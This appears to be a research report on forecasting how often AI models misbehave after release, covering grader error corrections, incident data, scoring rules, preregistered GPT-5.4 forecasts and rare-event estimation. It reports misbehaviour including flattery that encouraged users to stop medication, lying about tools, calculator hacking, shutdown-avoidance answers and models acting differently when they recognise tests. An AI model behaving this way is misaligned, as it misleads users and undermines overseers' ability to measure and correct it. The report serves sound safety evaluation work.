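False flags do not cancel in this way, and a grader that makes them can make a poor forecasting model look good. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 bad replies per 100,000 and the true rate is 40. If the grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000, the developer will record a forecast of 109 and an outcome of 136. The forecast was too low by a factor of 4, but the recorded figures differ by a factor of only 1.25.

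OpenAI's figures put some limit on this problem. The grader for violent wrongdoing flagged 15.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 16 in 100,000. That is a very low false-positive rate, but most of the flags could still be false. The developer could find out how many are by having people read the flagged replies, about 110 in a sample of 700,000. Finding the bad replies that the grader missed would take far more work, since they are scattered among the unflagged replies.

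A developer who knows both error rates can also solve the equation for the true rate. Statisticians call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders:

estimated true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

With 28 flags per 100,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000, the formula gives the true rate of 20 per 100,000. If the developer had wrongly estimated the false-positive rate at 20 per 100,000, the formula would have given 9.

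*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a set of replies that people have labelled. This is practical for common behaviours, but rare ones require a much larger set. If people check 200 replies that don't show the behaviour and find that the judge flagged none of them, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 per 100,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 such replies and again find none flagged.

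The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked conversations with agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations and has no false positives, the true defect rate is about 50%. But in one case the judge flagged none, and the correction then gives zero or a negative number no matter how many defects there are.

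The correction can go wrong, so some researchers publish it only alongside the raw figure. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, uses a judge that flags too much. It presents the uncorrected estimate as its main result and the corrected one as a check on how much judge error could matter. Pinterest also reports uncorrected rates, but switches to corrected ones when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. If a grader flags a behaviour in 20 of every 100,000 replies, that threshold is about 2 per 100,000.

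Dobi and colleagues point out that errors in labelling rare content mostly push the measured rate up, so they treat a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting that the rise is real, they label the same items again and send the ones that count most to human experts. They add that most of the content their grader wrongly flags is borderline, so an inflated rate still gives some information about what users are seeing.

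A developer comparing two releases must also assume that the grader makes the same errors on both models. If GPT-5.4 phrases its refusals in a way that confuses the grader and GPT-5.2 does not, the measured rate will rise even if the models' behaviour and the grader's instructions have not changed.

### What incident reports and compliance records leave out

Graders read only replies, so a developer needs other evidence to know whether anyone came to harm. Incident reports and records that companies file with regulators describe real events, but they are much less useful for checking a forecast rate.

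*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of automated driving, where American companies have filed such records for years. California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their miles driven and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate, but a company could lower its rate by testing on easier roads. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and some testing outside the state. California's motor vehicle department does not regard the reports as comparisons between companies, and it has since changed the reporting rules, so comparisons over time are difficult too.

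The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports instead. Crashes are closer to harm, but the reports don't include how many miles each company's cars drove. If one company has 30 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million, the second has fewer crashes but five times as many per mile. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about a crash, early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several reports can describe the same event.

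A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, although the result depends on whether the benchmark covers similar roads and conditions. They also note that Waymo was involved in the analysis, and that only an operator has such detailed mileage data. The people best able to make the comparison are therefore seldom the most independent. Even 7 million miles is too few to show a difference in rare, severe crashes, which takes hundreds of millions.

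For a chatbot, the equivalent of miles is the number of conversations, or the number in which the harm could have occurred. If reports of bad medical advice double while medical conversations triple, the rate of reports has fallen by a third. An outsider who didn't know the number of medical conversations would conclude that the AI model had become worse.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which an evaluator starts with the claim to be supported, then specifies the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, and who records events and how. A developer could adapt this to a forecast by deciding before release what would count as an incident, who would learn of it, and what to divide the total number of incidents by. Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept without testing it, and they leave open how well it would transfer from driving to other uses of AI.

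Records of AI incidents are less systematic than crash reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, observe that the main public databases mostly collect news events with some connection to an AI system. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The complaint is about what the police did, and the entry doesn't record how often the software fails. A count of such entries depends on what journalists chose to cover as well as on how much harm occurred.

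Reports from users have a similar bias. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default AI model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints revealed a failure that OpenAI had missed before release, but they did not show how often it occurred. Dai and colleagues note that the problem was unusually easy to notice because it affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A failure that affects a small group and produces nothing striking to share may attract no attention. Consistent with this, Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that broke the rules.

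It can also be hard to tell whether the AI model caused the harm. Around the time of the GPT-4o update, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Some of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so it could not fully explain them. Vaccine regulators address this problem by comparing the number of reports for a vaccine with the number they would normally expect. A similar method for AI would require knowing how often people develop delusions for other reasons, and how many of those people also use chatbots.

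Safeguards also complicate scoring, because they can stop an AI model's dangerous replies from reaching anyone. Suppose a developer forecasts 200 dangerous replies, filters block 190 of them, and nobody reports an incident. The forecast could still have been exactly right, and may even have been why the developer installed the filters. Someone checking it would need a record of the blocked replies, which an incident database is unlikely to contain.

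Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. California and the European Union have recently introduced rules on reporting serious incidents, but Bengio and colleagues consider these too new to assess. For now, incident reports can disprove a forecast that something will never happen and alert a developer to an unknown kind of failure, but they can't confirm a rate, so researchers have so far relied on graders to score forecasts numerically.

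### Scoring a forecast

In a forum post about their study, Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". In their own scorecard, they describe individual results with the factor error, which is easy to understand. They use the *binomial negative log-likelihood* for their statistical tests. It measures how improbable the observed outcome was according to the forecast.

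Suppose a grader reads N replies and flags K of them. A forecast p assigns a probability of p to each flagged reply and 1 − p to each unflagged one. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole series. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, reversing the sign makes lower numbers better, and dividing by N gives an average per reply. With q for the observed rate K/N, the loss is:

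loss per reply = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

A forecast of exactly zero would break this formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single flagged reply would then give the forecast an infinite loss, even if the developer had forecast zero only because the simulation was too small to contain a case. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a flagged reply and half an unflagged one to the counts:

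smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

Smoothing turns zero flags in 200,000 simulated replies into a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, and one flag into a forecast of 0.75. It hardly changes the forecasts for common behaviours. The statistical tests use smoothed forecasts and baselines but unsmoothed observed counts.

This loss is attractive mainly because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true rate, or the expected rate if the true one is uncertain. The factor error lacks this property. If a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the rate will be 10 per 100,000 and a 40% chance that it will be 90, the expected rate is 42, and forecasting 42 minimises the expected loss. But forecasting about 24 minimises the expected factor error. A developer judged by factor errors would therefore have a reason to report little more than half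 of the misbehaviour it expected.

The harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 shows how the scoring works. The simulation gave 36.5 per 100,000, the rate for the previous release was 56.0, and the observed rate was 63.4. Subtracting the baseline's loss from the simulation's leaves two terms:

- The simulation gave the flagged replies a lower probability than the baseline did. This costs it 0.000634 × ln(56.0 / 36.5), or about 27.1 × 10⁻⁵.
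- It gave the unflagged replies a slightly higher probability, which earns back about 19.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The difference is about +7.6 × 10⁻⁵, where a positive value means the simulation did worse than the baseline. It is small because it is an average over all replies, nearly all of which were harmless. Over 700,000 replies, it adds up to about 53. If the replies are independent, the observed count was e⁵³ times as probable under the baseline as under the simulation, so sampling noise in that count cannot explain the result.

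The same formula determines how much each category counts. For rare behaviours, a forecast that is too low by a factor of k loses approximately this much compared with a perfect one:

extra loss ≈ q × (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

The part in brackets depends only on the factor by which the forecast is off, and the formula multiplies it by the observed rate. A twofold error therefore gets a penalty 100 times as large for a behaviour seen in 200 of every 100,000 replies as for one seen in 2. The GPT-5.4 forecast for extremism was off by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by 2.5, but the second received a penalty about 40 times as large. So an average over categories mostly reflects the common behaviours, which need not be the most harmful. A developer more concerned about extremism than about fabricated facts would have to add weights for severity.

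The rule also penalises an underestimate less than an overestimate by the same factor. If the observed rate is 100 per 100,000, a forecast of 50 loses 19 × 10⁻⁵ compared with a perfect one, while a forecast of 200 loses 31 × 10⁻⁵. Before a release, however, the underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but it does not necessarily rank errors by how much trouble they would cause.

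### The registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

A research team that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its method look good. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by preregistration. Before looking at the outcomes, they filed their forecasts and the rules for judging them on the Open Science Framework, a public website that records the date of each filing.

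They had two main hypotheses. H1 was that the simulation would have a lower average loss than the previous release's rates across all 20 categories. H2 was that it would have a lower average loss than Challenging Prompts in the nine categories that the older test covers. To test H2, they had to convert the older test's scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the production rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate from its score.

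Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say they did so before the release. The outcome data were to cover two weeks, starting a week after release, and the window ran from 12 to 26 March. These dates imply a release on 5 March, a day before they filed. A difference in time zones might explain this, and in either case they filed before the window opened.

After the release, Williams and colleagues made the simulator more realistic and produced new forecasts, which they filed on 20 April. They kept the same categories, window, hypotheses and tests. The outcomes already existed by then, but they report that nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The public filing proves when they submitted the forecasts, but readers have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes.

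After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in what they had filed, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it made the older test more accurate. The other was the mistyped baseline for fabricated facts.

The table gives the average difference in loss at each stage, in units of 10⁻⁵. A negative number means that the simulation did better.

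| Stage | Against the previous rate (H1) | p | Against Challenging Prompts (H2) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, as filed | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of plus and minus signs, and 24 of these give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the corrected average, so p is 24/512, or 0.047. The test assumes the categories are independent, which would be false if a fault in the simulator lowered many forecasts at once. The GPT-5.4 forecasts show signs of such a fault.

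The simulation did not beat the "same rate as last time" forecast at any stage. In April it seemed to be ahead, though not significantly, but the typing error accounts for all of that lead. The mistyped rate was for fabricated facts, the most common behaviour, so correcting it from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000 shifts the average over all 20 categories by about 11 per 100,000, from −7.8 to +3.2.

Even with the right figures, three common behaviours out of the 20 categories mostly decide H1. The corrected differences add up to +64.6 × 10⁻⁵, and a positive total counts against the simulation. In the same units, fabricated facts contributed +99.6, calculator hacking +57.0 and lying about tools −97.4. The total would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts were left out, and would have been far higher without lying about tools.

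On H2 the simulation did perform better, with a p-value just under 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their caution is reasonable even though the corrections hurt their own method, because preregistration is meant to prevent people who know the results from choosing which numbers to recheck and when to stop. The only forecasts made on the original schedule, those of 6 March, did not beat the older test significantly either.

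Another weakness of H2 is that it tests the conversion formula along with the Challenging Prompts. A line fitted to only three points can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, while earlier releases had failed 7.7% to 16.3% of them. The line converted this score into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier scores were zero, so the fit depended entirely on the smoothing. The simulation's advantage came mostly from these two categories and sexual content, and the simulation did worse than the converted scores on harassment, self-harm and violence. A more cautious way of converting the same scores might have removed much of that advantage.

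### What a baseline shows when little has changed

Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so repeating the old figure gave a forecast within a factor of 1.5 in those categories. A simulation does better only if its error is smaller than the change itself, and OpenAI's was typically off by a factor of 1.5. Its failure on H1 is therefore unsurprising. For this release and by this score, a developer would have done at least as well by assuming that nothing would change, although this does not mean that the forecasts were worthless.

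Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller factor error than the baseline in 8 of these and in 3 of the other 9. In its public announcement, OpenAI also emphasises this group, calling it the most important for assessing risk before release. OpenAI mentions there that the GPT-5.4 forecasts were preregistered but leaves out the result of H1.

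Selecting large changes after the fact makes the comparison uneven, even though there is good reason to care most about them. By definition, the baseline is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category that changed that much, and by less in every other category. Almost any forecasting model with moderate errors would therefore tend to beat the baseline in the first group and do worse than it in the second. A developer about to release an AI model does not know which group a behaviour belongs to. If the simulation indicates that harassment will fall by a third, the score on categories that later turned out to have changed does not help the developer decide whether to believe it.

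The simulation does contain information that the old rates lack. Lying about tools more than tripled, from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198.2. No one could have predicted this increase from GPT-5.2's production rate. But the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, while the baseline was never wrong by more than a factor of about 6. Someone who mainly wants to avoid very large errors might have preferred the baseline.

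It may be better to combine the simulated rate with the previous rate. Averaging them in each of the 20 categories gives a lower total loss than either method alone. This calculation uses the published outcomes, so it is a suggestion for the next release, not evidence that the method works. The improvement also depends on the category for lying about tools. Without that category, the average would have done worse than the previous rates. A developer could register such a rule in advance, including how large a simulated change must be to override the previous rate.

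A release in which little changes is a poor test of either method. The baseline looks accurate, and the simulation has few large changes to detect. One release cannot show how often large changes occur, which determines how useful a simulation will be over time. The baseline also needs a previous rate. When calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, a forecast of "same as last time" would have been practically zero.

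## Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A developer may test an AI model on a very large sample of conversations and find no cases of a particular failure. The failure could still happen in use, because the model may handle more conversations in a day than the developer can test in a year. The larger the sample, the more the developer can conclude from finding no cases.

### When a test finds nothing

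Suppose a failure has the same small probability p in every conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that N conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. The highest plausible value of p, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If a developer finds no failures in 1 million conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million, according to what statisticians call the *rule of three*. At that rate, a product that handles 50 million conversations a week would produce 150 failures in that time.

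Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a deployment simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a developer who simulates 1 million conversations before release would miss it about nine times out of ten. If users then have 50 million conversations a week with the product, they would encounter the failure about five times a week. The developer would have to simulate 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

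The rule of three gives an upper limit, which can be far above the best single forecast. After zero flags in 200,000 replies, the smoothing formula that OpenAI's researchers used gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, while the rule gives a limit of 1.5 per 100,000, six times as high. A developer who must keep a severe failure below some rate needs the limit rather than the forecast.

The 3/N upper limit on the failure rate is too low if the grader misses failures or the conversations aren't independent. A grader that catches only one failure in five raises the limit to 15/N. If a failure depends on who the user is, and 1 million conversations come from 100,000 people, the developer has at most 100,000 independent cases.

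### How rare a new kind of failure can be before an audit misses it

The rule of three applies to a failure that someone knows to look for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misaligned behaviour not on their list. They registered a third hypothesis, H3, that no such behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate their audit could be expected to detect.

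To calculate that rate, they assumed that the audit would find every new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times among about 700,000 real conversations. They also assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any that were common enough. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the 5% equally among the ten kinds, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.
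2. Find how common a kind must be for the chance of seeing fewer than ten cases to be only 0.5%. The answer is about 20 expected cases. With only ten expected cases, the sample would contain fewer than ten 46% of the time.
3. Divide 20 by 700,000. The threshold is 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003%.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of failure, which is consistent with H3. But a failure just below the threshold would still occur about 1,400 times in a week of 50 million replies.

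Allowing for 100 kinds instead of ten would raise the threshold only from 2.86 to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption that the audit finds everything that occurs ten times matters far more. If the audit overlooked one in ten of the kinds it should find, and ten new kinds existed at exactly the threshold rate, the chance of missing at least one would be about 67% instead of 5%. If the audit detected only a fifth of individual cases and needed ten detected cases to identify a pattern, the threshold would be about 14 per 100,000, and the audit could easily miss a behaviour as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.2.

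The only support for this assumption so far is that the audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. A developer could test the audit further by removing a known category from its list and checking whether the audit rediscovers it. Even if it rediscovered all 20 of OpenAI's categories, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Known categories may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since people have already noticed them.

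### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A query that has never triggered an unwanted behaviour may still have some chance of triggering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the share of replies that would show the behaviour if the AI model answered the query repeatedly. Two queries can both look safe after one reply each, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

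The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then:

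ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake, since the minus sign doesn't follow from the line above. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the fitted line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2%.

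Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The researchers then used the word probabilities of one of four versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to calculate how likely it was to respond with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This didn't require generating any replies. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and tested them on simulated deployments of up to 90,000 queries that the forecasts had not used, or up to 500,000 when they drew from the 100,000 with repeats.

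They made three kinds of forecast, and compared each with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. They report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factor errors:

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
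| Chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large ratios come mostly from tiny probabilities, where even a huge relative error may have little practical effect. The method also tended to err in the safer direction, underestimating the worst query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

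Part of the error comes from relying on only ten queries. Averaging forecasts from many test sets reduced the error for the share of dangerous queries from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. A developer with one test set has to accept the larger error or run more queries.

The probability of one fixed sentence is an imperfect measure of danger, because an AI model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 replies to each query and checked whether a key word appeared in any of them. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. But the deployments contained at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for large errors of this kind. This method also takes a lot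 of computation, since testing 1,000 queries requires at least 100,000 replies.

The researchers got similar results without an attacker. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the AI model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Even when none of the instructions they tested made the misaligned answer the more likely one, they could forecast how many in the larger group would, typically to within a factor of 11. Forecasts using the bell curve were off by a factor of about 12,500. An AI model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

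The method fails when the ten most dangerous queries in the test don't help predict rarer, more dangerous ones. If an AI model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase that the test lacks, the highest scores reflect some other weakness. The method also hasn't been tested at the scale of a real product. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries, but their largest simulated deployment had 500,000, drawn with repeats from the same 100,000.

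### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by generating replies is slow. *Importance sampling* speeds this up by drawing samples from a source that produces the failure much more often, then giving each sample a weight that undoes the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if sample x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the sample's probability under the original source, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose 250 of 500 samples are failures, and each was 5,000 times as likely under the altered source as under the original. The estimated probability of failure under the original source is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original source, the researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing at least one failure.

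Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three tiny language models. They fed each model random strings of tokens (word fragments) and tried to estimate how often its top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They measured these by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The measured values are uncertain at the bottom of the range, where the rare token is the top choice only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

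Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for inputs that made the AI model produce a rare token, much as people do when they attack a model to find its weaknesses. It then weighted the results to estimate the token's probability. By Wu and Hilton's scoring, this worked better than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs.

The estimate is zero if the search fails to find any triggering input, which can happen even when such inputs exist. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with an AI model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error here because a developer could mistake it for evidence of safety.

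Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the methods on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's original comparison did not fully penalise these zeros. Their scoring rule could not handle zeros, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not make that adjustment because it requires the true probability, which the developer is trying to estimate.

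Parulekar and Liu introduced a proper scoring rule that gives estimates of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. Nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each, for example, give a probability of 1 in a billion. When the two kinds of error were penalised roughly equally, their method did best on two of the three AI models and tied with the extrapolation method on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the extrapolation method did best because its estimates were usually too high. A developer worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the extrapolation method because of this bias.

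### Estimating the chance of a harmful reply

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole replies from larger AI models. For a fixed query, they estimate how often the AI model would answer harmfully. They create an unsafe version of the same AI model by changing its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then sample from a blend of this version and the original, or switch back to the original after the first part of the reply, and choose the combination that should give the least noisy estimates. If they changed the AI model too much, it would write harmful replies that the original would almost never give, and the estimate would depend on a few replies with enormous weights.

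They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small AI models with publicly available weights. For each request, they estimated the share of harmful replies from 1,000 altered samples and compared it with the share among 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates were close, and the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions, though they tried only 20 questions for each.

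A single reply to a request reveals little about whether a model will answer it harmfully at least once in 10,000 ordinary replies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When its word choice could vary and it replied to each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Some of this increase could come from errors by the AI judge that labelled the replies. Even if every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. The judge can't have been that unreliable with every AI model, because it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

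The check on the estimates covers only fairly common failures. If none of 10,000 ordinary replies to a request is harmful, the true probability of a harmful reply could still be anything up to 3 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no direct observation supports these low estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could not use it on most commercial models.

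### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million. With the wording "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%.

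Choosing the highest of 25 estimates could exaggerate the effect, since some will be high by chance. To check, the researchers generated 100 ordinary replies to each of 100 original requests and to the worst rewording of each:

| AI model | Originals with a harmful reply | Worst rewordings with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

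The effect is evidently real, so a developer can't establish that a request is safe by testing only one wording of it, however many replies the test samples. Users will ask in their own words, so a forecast has to cover a range of queries as well as a range of replies.

Angell and colleagues made such a forecast by using 30% of the reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%. Let F be the share of test queries whose chance of a harmful reply is below some limit. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is then:

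1 − F^n

If 1% of test queries exceed the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new ones will. The forecasts matched the held-out queries well, but the test was easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. Putting all versions of each request in the same group would have made the test harder. The formula also can't extrapolate as Jones and colleagues' method does. If no test query exceeds the limit, F is 1 and the forecast probability is zero for any number of new queries.

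### When the queries change

Importance sampling could also make rare failures easier to find and measure in deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. If no failures turn up, however, this adds little assurance unless the developer is right about where failures occur. Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons, and a developer replays 500,000 of these and 500,000 others without finding a failure. By the rule of three, the upper limit for failures in weapons conversations is 0.06 per million conversations overall, but the limit for failures in the other 99% is about 6 per million. An ordinary random sample of 1 million conversations with no failures would have given an overall limit of 3 per million.

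All these calculations assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave other cases to later work. Their deployment queries came from the same AI model and the same instructions as their test queries, and Angell and colleagues split a single set of rewordings. The results therefore support forecasts about more queries from the same source, but do not show how accurate the forecasts would be after a change in users, tools or attackers.

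Attackers are especially hard to cover because they look for queries that work and repeat them. If a phrase that defeats an AI model's safeguards goes from 1 in 10 million queries to 1 in 10,000 after someone posts it online, the failures it causes become 1,000 times as common. New tools also limit these methods, as they do deployment simulation.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities among live queries and updating the fitted line. The forecasts would then reflect what people currently ask, but the developer would learn about a new attack only after someone had started using it.

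## Whether behaviour under test carries over to real use

Estimates of rare failures assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and that an AI model will respond to a query the same way whether it comes from a tester or a customer. The second assumption may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, argues that evaluation awareness undermines the conclusions people draw from tests unless developers counteract it.

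The size of the distortion depends on how often the AI model takes a conversation for a test, and on how much this changes its behaviour. Write s for the share of conversations it takes for tests, a for its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b for its rate in the rest. Then:

rate of misbehaviour = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The same formula gives the misbehaviour rate in testing and in real use, but s, the share of conversations the model takes for tests, differs between the two. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 1% of the others, and that it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its misbehaviour rate in real use is then 0.955%. If it recognises every test conversation, testing gives a rate of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 10. If it recognises only half of them, testing gives 0.55%, which is too low by a factor of about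 1.7.

### Measuring how often an AI model recognises a test

The simplest way to measure whether an AI model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* (2025) describes an early study that did this, by researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme. They gave nine AI models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, and two people did the same task for comparison. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. People did better on ordinary chats, scoring 0.81 against 0.71 to 0.77 for the best AI models. Some AI models could also tell what a test was for, but they all guessed "test" too often.

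Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. For detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each finished conversation as a test or real traffic. For spoken awareness, an AI monitor checked GPT-5.2's chain of reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

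| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
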